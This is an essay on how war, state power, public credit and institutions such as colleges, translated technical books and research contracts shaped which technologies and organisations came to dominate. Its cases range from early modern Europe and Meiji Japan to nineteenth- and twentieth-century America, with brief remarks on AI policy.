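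Google's breadth may also have slowed it down. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot five years later. One plausible reason is that chatbots threatened search advertising, which made Google most of its money, much as digital cameras threatened Kodak's film. But Google's most valuable assets, including its data centres and billions of users, were still useful after the change, unlike Kodak's.

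## How political power and the state decide the winner

James Duke combined the leading American cigarette makers soon after New Jersey changed its company law to allow it. Scholars who explain transitions mainly through politics think rules like this helped most winners. In their view, people with power decide who may own a technology and who may compete, so the most efficient option wins only among those they allow. The winner can then spend part of its gains on keeping the rules as they are. If this is right, an invention that would make a whole country richer can fail because it threatens the people in power.

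### War, taxes and credit

The centralised state was once a new kind of organisation with competitors. Europe in 1500 had kingdoms, city-states, leagues of trading towns and many lords with private armies. By 1800, centralised states controlled most of the continent. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) attributes this mainly to war.

Rulers fought to hold off their competitors, and gunpowder made fighting more expensive. Cannon could knock down old castle walls, so a ruler needed artillery, thicker fortifications and a large permanent army. In a later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly put the French army at 18,000 men in 1500 and 400,000 in 1700. A ruler could pay for one campaign by conquest or by seizing a rich subject's money, but to pay for an army every year, he had to tax regularly and borrow from merchants until the taxes came in.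 For this he needed officials and dependable relations with lenders. Rulers also disarmed lords who might resist them, as Louis XIII of France did when he destroyed rebel castles. According to Tilly, none of these rulers set out to create a national state.

Tilly compared this to a protection racket, because rulers often charged people for protection from dangers the rulers themselves had caused. In an example he borrowed from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince spends 50 million pounds on armed force, collects 75 million in taxes for it, and keeps the remaining 25 million. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of that tax, while a foreign competitor pays another prince 15 pounds for the same protection. This 5-pound advantage gives the merchant a reason to support his prince.

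A ruler needed both soldiers and lenders. *Millennium of European State Formation* (Stuurman, 1995) summarises Tilly's argument that states with both people and money won out over city-states, which had too few people, and monarchies that relied purely on force, which had too little money.

Tilly admitted that his 1985 essay contained no real evidence, and later research has found exceptions. *Paying for War and Building States* examines cases that scholars had placed in each of his categories and finds that the balance between money and force does not explain their outcomes. Some governments under heavy military and financial pressure never built strong tax systems. Much depended on whether their creditors belonged to the ruling coalition, and on whether those creditors were mainly lenders or borrowers in their other business. War may therefore create the need for a strong state without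 producing one. Nelson similarly found that an industry does not always get the institutions it needs.

### Why states outlasted leagues and city-states

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt objected that the state's competitors were not weak. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly north German trading towns, defeated Denmark and imposed a peace on it in 1370. Venice had one of the strongest navies in the Mediterranean. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), Spruyt argued that states had an organisational advantage as well as a military one, because a single authority had the final say within fixed borders.

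A king could gradually impose common coins, weights and courts, although local lords often profited from the differences. The Hanseatic League had no common currency, and its towns could ignore the decisions of its assembly. A king could also sign a treaty with a foreign power and make his subjects keep it. English negotiators repeatedly asked the League for a list of its member towns, but it avoided giving a definite one because a listed town might have to pay for another's misconduct. States came to prefer dealing with other states, which gave everyone else a reason to join or imitate one. The League's assembly last met in 1669.

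City-states lasted longer because they could make binding treaties. Venice, for example, kept its independence until 1797. But cities like Venice tended to rule the towns around them as possessions rather than merge them into one economy.

Spruyt's account is partly about efficiency, since common weights make trade cheaper. But states also prefer to deal with other states, which works more like Arthur's lock-in. The Dutch Republic is hard to explain on Spruyt's account. It was a loose federation of provinces that often disagreed, yet in the seventeenth century it was Europe's richest country and borrowed more cheaply than its centralised neighbours.

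### English public borrowing after 1688

England's kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and the Crown forced the lenders to renew the loan each year. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent, and it repaid nothing until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

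James II's opponents removed him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the political settlement that followed made the government's promises believable. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where wealthy people had many representatives. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each long-term loan, the government began to set aside a new tax to pay the interest.

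In 1694 the English government went further and let the subscribers to a large loan form the Bank of England. The Bank managed the government's loans and needed Parliament's consent to lend to the Crown. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its best source of new money. Officials feared that few people would subscribe, but investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within two weeks.

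North and Weingast give these figures for the debt and for selected loans:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% on two loans of 1694 |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Borrowers who want much more money normally have to pay a higher interest rate. England's debt grew more than fiftyfold while its interest rate fell, which suggests that lenders came to see England as a safer borrower. In 1697 the debt was about 40 per cent of national income, and most of it had paid for war against France. North and Weingast conclude that England could not have beaten France without this money. Their claim fits the long series of wars up to 1763 better than it fits the first war, which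 ended close to a draw in 1697.

On this account, limits on the king's power made him stronger. William had given up the freedom to cheat his lenders, so he could borrow enough to raise an army that James II could never have afforded.

### How quickly lenders responded

Evidence on interest rates casts doubt on the idea that the new constitution reassured lenders. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of war and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which a British constitution can't explain, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, adds that interest rates in London had already fallen to Amsterdam's level by 1680, then diverged again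 from 1688 until the 1730s.

Cox (2012) replies in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that a better constitution should mainly affect the amount and length of loans, rather than their price. Charging an unreliable king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so careful lenders offer him less money for a shorter time. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but had £4.1 million by 1705 and £29.6 million by 1715. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and were three times that by 1700.

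Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which change mattered. He points to Parliament's new habit of granting taxes for short periods. William and Mary's income was about £2.90 million a year, of which £2.21 million came from taxes that Parliament could let lapse. Cox assumes that this would take a year and discounts it at 10 per cent:

2.21 ÷ 1.10 ÷ 2.90 ≈ 69 per cent

The same calculation for James II gives 7 per cent. Parliament could therefore threaten William with a far larger loss, and it used this power to gain a veto over new borrowing. William resisted until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war.

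Cox's evidence strongly suggests that something important changed soon after 1688, but Sussman and Yafeh are right that lenders were slow to treat Britain as a safe country. A government that reformed its constitution to lower its borrowing costs might have had to wait forty years for them to fall.

The debt may also have helped industry, although economists often fear that government borrowing takes money away from private investment. Ventura and Voth argue in *Debt into Growth* that easily traded government bonds drew British nobles away from low-return projects such as farm improvements. Old industries then needed less labour and other resources, which raised profits in textiles and iron. These new industries could benefit because they relied little on outside finance.

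### Why a ruler may block a profitable technology

A ruler who can tax a growing economy should welcome new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why many did not. They call the reason the political replacement effect, and it works as follows:

1. A new technology would raise output, and with it the ruler's revenue.
2. It would also disturb the existing order, for instance by enriching merchants or gathering workers in cities.
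3. The ruler's opponents would then find it easier to remove him, and a ruler who has lost power can't tax anyone.
4. He therefore compares a larger revenue that he may not keep with a smaller one that he probably will.

In a simplified version, the ruler allows the technology if

*p*₁ × *a* > *p*₀

where *a* is the factor by which it multiplies his revenue, *p*₁ is his chance of keeping power with it, and *p*₀ is his chance without it. Suppose it raises revenue from 100 to 150:

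| Ruler's position | Expected revenue without it | Expected revenue with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100 × 98% = 98 | 150 × 95% = 142.5 | Allow |
| Threatened | 100 × 90% = 90 | 150 × 50% = 75 | Block |
| Facing strong competition | 100 × 40% = 40 | 150 × 45% = 67.5 | Allow |

Rulers are most likely to block a new technology when they are safe for now but might lose power if it spreads. A secure ruler has little to fear from the change, while one with strong competitors will probably lose power anyway unless he does something popular.

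A ruler is more likely to block a new technology when he has income that depends on holding office. Suppose the technology would raise his income from 100 to 150 but cut his chance of staying in power from 90 to 70 per cent. He should allow it, because his expected income would rise from 90 (90 per cent of 100) to 105 (70 per cent of 150). If he also receives 100 from feudal estates that he would lose along with power, his expected income would fall from 180 to 175, so he blocks it.

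The theory differs from the familiar idea that people resist inventions that cost them money, because those who keep political power can tax the gainers to make up their losses. British landowners dominated government for much of the nineteenth century and did not try to stop industrialisation, even though it reduced the value of their land. In Prussia, the landowning Junkers opposed factories in the east until about 1850. They became more favourable once an alliance with industrialists protected their position.

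### Russia before and after the Crimean War

In Russia under Nicholas I, the finance minister, Egor Kankrin, opposed railways and complained that they encouraged needless travel. In 1849 the government restricted new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow, where it feared a large population of factory workers. The Habsburg rulers had similar fears and, according to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

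Nicholas did build a railway between St Petersburg and Moscow, but Russia had no line south of Moscow when British and French troops landed in Crimea in 1854. After Russia lost the war, its government changed its policy, and the railways grew from about 1,000 miles in 1860 to about 33,000 in 1900. The earlier fears proved reasonable. Industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905, which forced the tsar to accept an elected parliament.

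Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, which set Britain in 1900 at 100. In 1860 Russia stood at 8, Germany at 15 and Britain at 64. By 1913 Russia had reached only 20 and Germany 85. Blocking is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Russia was poor and very large, and until 1861 serfdom, itself a political choice, kept millions of peasants from moving to factory towns. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative, but they show convincingly that some rulers feared industry for political reasons.

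### How a shock can widen small differences

Political differences between countries may stay small for centuries until a large shock, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a critical juncture, magnifies them. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells their best-known example, the Black Death of the fourteenth century. The plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's people, so the surviving workers could demand higher wages. In Eastern Europe lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger, while in Western Europe workers gained power and feudalism weakened.

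English lords tried to use their power to cap wages, although Nagar and Eaves state that Western lords did not. Parliament set maximum wages in 1351, and resentment of such laws contributed to the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. The difference was that the laws largely failed. Peasants in much of the West had somewhat stronger village organisations and more towns to escape to. Before the plague, these advantages made little difference because lords could easily find other workers.

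The example does not fit the theory neatly. Serfdom in Eastern Europe hardened mainly in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, long after the first outbreak, and growing grain exports gave lords another reason to tie workers to the land. It is also hard to predict which small differences will matter, while a scholar who already knows that East and West diverged can always find some earlier difference between them.

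Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another critical juncture. They think countries' institutions will diverge most if AI advances quickly and a few countries control it, and least if it advances slowly and spreads widely. They also argue that a winning institution needs other institutions to support it. For example, they say industrial corporations flourished because they could raise large amounts of capital, and British fire insurers flourished by making it safer to build factories. The point about corporations fits railways better than the first cotton mills, most of which belonged to families or partnerships. British law made it hard to form a company with tradable shares until 1825.

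### Electricity in Chicago, Berlin and London

*Networks of Power* (1983), by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, compares three cities that had access to the same inventions. By the 1890s engineers knew how to send electricity across a whole city from a few large power stations. Large stations used less coal per unit of power, and connecting customers who needed power at different times reduced the equipment required. Suppose a district of homes needs 10 megawatts in the evening and 4 by day, while a district of factories needs 10 by day and 4 in the evening. Two separate stations would need 20 megawatts of capacity in total, but a shared system would never have to supply more than 14.

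In Chicago, Samuel Insull took over a small electricity company in 1892, bought its competitors and sold cheap power to streetcar lines. In Berlin, a single private company linked to the electrical manufacturer AEG supplied the city. Its contract gave the municipality a share of the income and the right to buy the company, which it did in 1915.

London was the largest of the three cities, but shortly before the First World War it had:

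- 65 electricity suppliers
- 70 power stations
- 49 types of supply system
- 10 frequencies
- 32 voltages for transmission and 24 for distribution

The average London station could produce about 5,300 kilowatts, only slightly more than the 5,000 that one turbine could produce in the station Insull opened on Fisk Street in 1903. A Londoner who moved to another district might find that their lamps and motors no longer worked.

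Hughes blamed politics for London's expensive electricity system. An Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, which discouraged investors, and Parliament did not extend the period to 42 years until 1888. London's many local authorities guarded their powers, and several ran their own stations. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz backed a plan to supply much of London from large modern stations, but Parliament did not pass it. The authorities understandably distrusted private monopolies after their experience with gas and water, and they answered to local voters. Still, people with a legal right to obstruct change kept the expensive system in place for decades.

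Politics also mattered in Chicago, where a group of aldermen created a rival company with a fifty-year franchise in 1897, hoping to make Insull buy it at a high price. But Insull had already secured exclusive rights to the equipment of the main American manufacturers, so the aldermen could not build anything, and he bought the franchise for $50,000. Insull therefore needed both the assets that Teece describes and the city's permission.

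London, Chicago and Berlin provide good evidence that political arrangements can hold back a better system, because the technology was the same and the results differed greatly. But Chicago and Berlin built similar systems under very different rules, and in 1926 Parliament created a board to connect Britain's best stations through a national grid. Politics seems to have decided how long London kept an inefficient system and who owned the efficient ones, but it had less influence on the design of efficient systems.

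### Who gains from the technologies a society chooses

People with power can also encourage one kind of technology over another. Acemoglu's *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025), based on his Nobel lecture, offers a framework for both blocking and steering technology. It models a society with a rich group that holds power and a poorer group that does not. A frontier shows the best combinations of welfare the two groups can reach. Better institutions or technologies move the frontier outwards, while a tax, or a technology that favors one group, can move society along it.

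With some invented numbers, suppose a new technology would change the two groups' incomes like this:

| | Rich group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 20 |
| With the technology | 50 | 70 |
| With the technology and a tax that favours the rich | 70 | 50 |

Total income would rise from 80 to 120. If the rich have no practical way to impose the tax, they lose 10 and resist the technology, which makes them what Acemoglu calls economic losers. If they can impose it and expect to stay in power, they gain 10 and welcome the technology. But if the technology enriches the poorer group enough for it to take control of the government, the rich can't count on the tax. They may then resist for political reasons, as in the replacement effect.

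Steering matters when several technologies are possible. A company can use AI to replace its workers or to help them do more. Automation usually favours the owners of machines, and Acemoglu argues that too much of it can reduce total output, because machines take over tasks that people would have done better. He thinks that beliefs, as well as prices, influence this choice. For example, developers who think artificial general intelligence is possible and desirable are likely to put more effort into replacing people.

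Acemoglu's main historical evidence comes from former European colonies. Where disease killed many settlers, Europeans more often set up institutions to extract wealth, and these countries tend to have a weaker rule of law and export fewer technologically advanced goods today. The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that the mortality figures for 36 of the 64 countries in the original study came from other countries. The link between institutions and technology is still plausible, but its size is uncertain, and it is little help in predicting which technologies a government will favour.

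### Frey's warning about central control

A government can also harm a technology it wants to promote. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that central control works fairly well when people already know what to build, but badly when they don't, because progress then depends on many people trying different things. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but its planned electronics centre at Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley's competing firms.

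He sees a milder version of the problem in Japan. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving production processes. Close ties among large companies suited this work but were less useful once software became more important. American antitrust policy opened markets to newcomers by breaking up AT&T and putting pressure on IBM.

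The Pentagon's large role in early American computing fits Frey's argument less well. But the Pentagon dealt with many universities and companies, which could pursue different designs. Frey's argument is better as a warning against letting one authority make all the choices than against public money.

Frey writes that the Chinese state now directs licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable companies. Firms with weaker connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be more innovative but have little legal protection. Acemoglu points to a study of Chinese universities that found researchers changed their topics to please the deans and officials who control their funding and promotion. Frey also criticises the United States, where non-compete agreements slow the spread of knowledge and large companies lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

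Frey supported his case with test results suggesting that large language models were reaching their limits. Later models have surpassed those results, and many of the best came from a few very large companies, so concentration evidently hasn't stopped progress so far. His argument could still hold later if AI comes to need ideas that the leading companies have no reason to try.

### Whether competition between states punishes those who block

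If countries compete, a ruler who blocks useful technology risks losing to one who does not, and Acemoglu and Robinson include this risk in their model. The threatened ruler in the earlier example expected 90 from blocking the technology and 75 from allowing it. Suppose he now faces a foreign army, and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving it with the old technology and a 90 per cent chance with the new. Blocking is then worth 90 × 60% = 54 and allowing is worth 75 × 90% = 67.5, so he now allows the technology.

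Russia after the Crimean War and Japan both fit this well. Japan's leaders began the Meiji reforms after Western warships forced open its ports. Prussia legally freed its serfs in 1807, soon after Napoleon defeated it, although many peasants did not get the full benefit until the 1850s or later. Competition of this kind could explain why European states generally became better at taxing, borrowing and using new technology even though many of their rulers disliked change.

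Foreign military threats can put only weak pressure on a government to adopt new technology, as they did in China. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842, and Britain and France defeated it again in 1860. Yet in 1877 the Chinese government bought the country's first commercial railway, which foreign merchants had built near Shanghai without proper permission, and tore it up. The government had good reason to resent the railway's owners, but it also built very little track of its own until the 1890s. The Qing dynasty survived until 1912. Rulers of a large country can lose several wars before they lose power, and they may fear their own subjects more than a foreign army.

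Military competition also does little to correct bad arrangements inside a country. London's districts used ten different electrical frequencies, but this inefficiency did not bring a threat of invasion. The First World War made the waste harder to ignore because munitions factories needed a lot of power. Even so, the national grid required an Act of Parliament, which was passed eight years after the war ended.

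Fear of a foreign competitor can also lead a government to take more control. In Tilly's account, rulers raised taxes and disarmed their lords to fight other rulers. A government that sees AI as a contest with another country is less likely to block it but more likely to favour a few trusted companies. Frey thinks this kind of control will hold the technology back.

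## Whether supporting institutions cause dominance or follow it

German dye companies needed university chemists to succeed, and their success later helped pay for a new chemistry institute in Berlin. Successful nations and firms usually have good schools, lenders and laws, but this may be partly because they can afford them. A government that wants to catch up needs to know whether these institutions cause success or only result from it, because copying them will help only if they cause it.

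### Why histories of winners are not enough

Historians tend to study countries and industries that succeeded. Suppose 40 countries found technical colleges and 4 of them become industrial leaders, while 10 others do not and 1 of them becomes a leader. Countries in both groups become leaders at the same rate, 10 per cent. But a historian who studied only the five leaders would see that four had colleges, and could take this as strong evidence that colleges help, because the study would leave out the 36 countries that had colleges and did not become leaders.

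Research on nineteenth-century governments suffers from this selection bias. In *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, Juhász and Steinwender (2023) point out that many countries that tried to promote industry still have very little, and they want more research on those failures. They also note that governments often introduced several policies together, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Some governments acted because industry or voters demanded it, so the policy may have followed an industry's growth. Juhász and Steinwender conclude that nobody yet knows how much of the century's industrialisation was due to government policy.

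A careful case history can put events in order, as Murmann's did for dyes. But nobody can rerun German history without the universities. A natural experiment comes closer to doing so. It is an event that gives support to some places or industries and not to others, for reasons that have little to do with how well they were going to do anyway. Researchers then compare the two groups:

effect = (change with support) − (change without support)

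If patents rise from 100 to 150 a year in towns that received a college, and from 100 to 130 in similar towns that did not, the estimated effect of the college is 20 extra patents a year, not 50. This estimate is right only if patents would have grown equally in both groups without the colleges. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether patents were growing at the same rate in both groups before the colleges opened.

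### How Japan acquired technical books

Japan built much of its institutional support before it had any industrial success to pay for it. American warships forced the country open in 1854, and it began to trade with the West in 1858. The Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought in a government committed to learning from abroad. Yet in 1883 about 80 per cent of Japan's exports were still primary products. Over the next thirteen years the share of manufactures tripled to about 60 per cent.

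Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, propose that Japanese entrepreneurs had only just become able to read about how modern manufacturing worked. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84 per cent of the books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. The true share of the four languages may be higher, because a cyberattack had made the British Library's catalogue unavailable.

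Translating these books was hard because Japanese had no words for things like railways and telegraphs. Soon after the American ships arrived, the shogun's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to work on the problem. Translators built new words from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew. The telegraph became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Translators also had to use the same word for the same thing, so they needed a dictionary. The Institute printed 200 copies of an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and many more in 1866. A dictionary two to three times as large, with much more technical vocabulary, followed in 1871. The number of new words entering Japanese each year rose from about 100 before the 1860s to more than 1,000 after 1871.

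Ishikawa Masatatsu had to manage without one. He founded Japan's first cotton-spinning mill with the help of an English book, but he could read Dutch but not English, so the book had to be translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a feudal lord hired him as a technical adviser.

Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, since a competitor could paraphrase a translated book and sell its own version, so the state did most of the translating. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the people they could identify who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. The true share is probably higher because biographical dictionaries don't list every job. Translators produced only 8 Western technical books in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Counting original works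 as well as translations, Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before about 1880 and 2,823 from before about 1890. Only English and French had more than 2,823 in 1870.

### Which industries had most to learn

If the books mattered, the industries with most to learn from British technology should have gained most. To identify them, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of 460 English-language manuals, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of word counts, gave less weight to words that appear everywhere, and calculated how well the lists matched:

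relevance = (*p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …) ÷ (√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …) × √(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …))

Here *p*₁ is the count of the first word in the patents, *m*₁ is its count in the industry's manuals, and so on for every other word. The score is 1 if the words appear in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no words in common. With three words and some invented counts:

| | "spindle" | "engine" | "hearth" | Relevance |
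|---|---|---|---|---|
| British patents | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| Yarn manual | 4 | 3 | 0 | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Charcoal manual | 0 | 5 | 12 | 20 ÷ (5 × 13) ≈ 0.31 |

Real texts contain far more words, so real scores are much lower. Textile yarn scores highest, at 0.146, and charcoal is near the bottom, at about 0.007. The measure does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, which is a strength because officials may have translated most for the industries they already expected to succeed.

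Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, if a Japanese industry's relevance score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, with a margin of error from about 6 to 19 points. Its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, although this figure is inferred from trade patterns because direct measurements are scarce. Relevance accounts for only about 11 per cent of the differences in export growth among Japanese industries.

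The trade data cover 37 regions, some of them countries and others colonies or groups of countries. The same difference in relevance went with very different results among them:

| Region | Difference in annual export growth |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 points |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 points |
| All other regions | −7.0 points |

Juhász and colleagues stress that regions with technical books did better than those without, by 7.8 points for the four European languages. But relevance by itself made almost no difference in the European-language regions, so only Japan shows a large gain. They suggest, reasonably, that Japan had more to learn as a latecomer. The comparison between regions with and without books is weaker evidence than the timing within Japan, because the regions without books also lacked many other things.

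Between 1875 and 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the industries closest to British patents, as they did in the rest of Asia. Measured from 1875 to 1890, exports grew slightly faster in those industries, but the difference could have been due to chance. By 1895, closeness to British patents was strongly associated with faster export growth. The change came just after the rapid growth in books, 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Restoration.

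### Rival explanations for Japan's growth

Japan's opening to trade came too early to explain a sudden change in the 1880s, and so did most of the Meiji reforms, which the government had begun by 1875. Protective tariffs are also an unlikely cause, because treaties with the Western powers kept Japan's import duties very low until 1899. Japan's currency was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold, so Japanese goods became cheaper in Europe and America. But a cheap currency should have helped exporters of raw silk as well as cotton yarn.

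Some independent evidence counts against the idea that Japan prospered by copying Western political institutions, though it is weak. In 2000, Sussman and Yafeh, whose later work on English debt cast doubt on the effects of the 1688 revolution, studied how investors in Japanese government debt reacted to the Meiji reforms. Most reforms, including the founding of the Bank of Japan, the constitution and the first parliamentary elections, produced no measurable market response. Only the land tax reform and the gold standard did. The evidence is weak because bondholders care about whether a government will repay them, and a reform can help a cotton mill without making the government a safer borrower.

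The land tax of 1873 may have helped industry indirectly, because it paid for much of the government's effort to learn from the West. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China. The money supported schools, translators, and 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. The share of eligible boys in elementary school rose from 40 per cent in 1874 to 91 per cent in 1890, so many more young workers could read just when exports began to change. Juhász and colleagues treat schooling as a complement to the translated books, since a manual is useless to someone who can't read it.

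Industry may also have created some of the demand for technical books, since a growing cotton industry gives publishers more readers for cotton manuals. The number of technical books and the share of manufactured exports rose in the same decade, so the totals alone don't show which came first. But the dictionaries came earlier, when Japan had hardly any modern industry to create demand for them. The state's effort therefore probably came first, even if industry later sustained the demand for books.

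The export result holds when textiles, iron and metal products, or Asian customers are excluded, and after controlling for how much steam power each industry used. It also barely changes when American patents from 1861 to 1879 replace the British ones. This supports the result, but it also suggests that the measure reflects how close an industry was to modern manufacturing in general, and so can't show which inventions the Japanese learned from books.

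Technical books were not sufficient for growth. China had about 1,000 of them in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but in 1961, after the Great Leap Forward, its income per person was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues also suggest that books in the local language were necessary outside Western Europe, but one successful country is not enough evidence to establish that.

### Post offices and American patents

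In 1841 postmasters made up 79 per cent of the American federal government's civilian workforce. *State Capacity and American Technology* (Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson, 2016) therefore uses the number of post offices in a county as a rough measure of the state's presence there. A post office could help inventors directly by carrying their letters and newspapers, and it carried patent applications free of charge. It also indicated that inventors there were likely to have access to courts and secure property rights.

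One study followed 935 counties from 1837 to 1899, comparing each county with its own past and adjusting for population and nationwide changes. New post offices made little difference to patents at first, but counties that opened more of them had more patents a couple of decades later. In a county with no patents and no post office, opening one eventually went with 0.18 more patents on average. That figure fell to 0.05 when the estimate allowed for different trends in counties with more slavery, literacy, farm wealth or manufacturing. Over 70 per cent of the original link therefore seems to reflect the kind of county that got post offices.

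Acemoglu and colleagues tested for reverse causation by checking whether patents rose before post offices opened, and found no sign of this. They also cite evidence that post offices in places such as Oklahoma often arrived before the settlers. This makes it unlikely that inventors attracted the post offices. But the same pattern would appear if officials were good at guessing which counties were about to grow, since those counties would have had more patents later anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that they have not firmly established a causal effect.

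### Colleges and the towns that almost got one

A more convincing comparison is between places that received the support and places that nearly did. American towns competed to host new colleges, and Andrews (2023), in *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?*, used historical accounts of how sites were chosen to identify the runners-up. Counties that won a college went on to produce 62 per cent more patents a year than those that narrowly lost. Since the runners-up were also strong candidates, the difference is unlikely to come from colleges choosing places that were already promising.

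Whether teaching or research produced the extra patents is much less clear. Only 12 per cent of the patents in a college's county came from its alumni or faculty. If a runner-up county had 100 patents, the college county would have 162, about 19 of them from alumni or faculty. Even if none of those 19 would have existed without the college, they would make up less than a third of the extra 62.

Some of the losing towns received a state capital, an insane asylum or a penitentiary as consolation. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, counties with colleges produced only modestly more patents than these runners-up. Andrews concludes that population growth may be the most important reason for the gain, since any large public institution brings in people, and some of them invent things.

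Colleges with a technical focus also raised local patenting little more than other colleges did. This is weak evidence against Ding's claim that engineering schools were central to America's rise, because the comparison is between counties, and an engineer who trained in a small town and took a job in Chicago would add nothing to the small town's patents. The same problem affects Andrews's *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output*, which found that land-grant colleges increased local invention but improved local farm yields and output only slightly, by amounts too uncertain to rely on. Farmers in the losing counties could plant the same new seeds, so comparing counties would miss any gains they shared.

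### Wartime research contracts

In the Second World War, the American government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development to pay firms and universities for military research. It signed 2,254 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work including radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

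Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined what happened to the places that received this money. They tracked patents for each pair of county and technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory. Middlesex's communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back when it ended, but by 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level. Before 1940, pairs across the country that later received a lot of money had followed the same trend as the others. By 1970, those with the most funding produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with none.

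Most of the growth came from firms that had not held wartime contracts, including new firms and others that moved in, and from patents that did not cite wartime inventions. The effect was similar in places with high and low government funding after the war, so continued public money is not the main explanation. The effect was roughly twice as large in counties with a leading university, which suggests that universities and research contracts were complements.

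The gains came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s. The government had placed contracts with whoever could deliver good results quickly, so its support followed earlier success and then added to it. Murmann described the same kind of feedback loop in German dyes, but here there is stronger evidence that the support had an effect of its own. The concentration of gains in these counties also suggests that a similar contract in a county with few inventors would have achieved much less.

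Some doubt remains about whether the contracts caused the later dominance. The government chose projects for their military use, without much thought for later sales, so it is less likely to have been simply backing future commercial winners. But the best physics laboratories might have taken the lead in electronics after 1945 even without the contracts, and similar growth before 1940 doesn't rule this out.

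The local estimates also measure the gap between places, which can widen without any increase in invention. If two counties each have 100 patents and inventors responsible for 10 move from one to the other, the counts become 110 and 90, but the country has no more patents than before. Gross and Sampat therefore compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies that had received the most funding, American patents grew over 50 per cent more than foreign ones after the war. Because they compared technologies within each country, general war damage in Europe can't easily explain the difference. Heavy American military demand for electronics during the Cold War might explain part of it.

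### From invention to dominance

The studies differ both in how well they establish a cause and in what they measure:

| Support | Evidence for a causal effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges | Strong for the institution as a whole, weak for its teaching | Local patents |
| Wartime research contracts | Fairly strong, in places that were already inventive | Local and national patents |
| Technical books in the local language | Fairly strong, but only for Japan | Export and productivity growth by industry |
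| Post offices | A correlation with plausible timing | Local patents |

The case for patent law, public credit, technical standards and lobbying networks still rests mainly on case histories and comparisons of a few countries. That doesn't make these supports less important. A national constitution is harder to study than a college because it applies to the whole country at once, leaving no runner-up for comparison.

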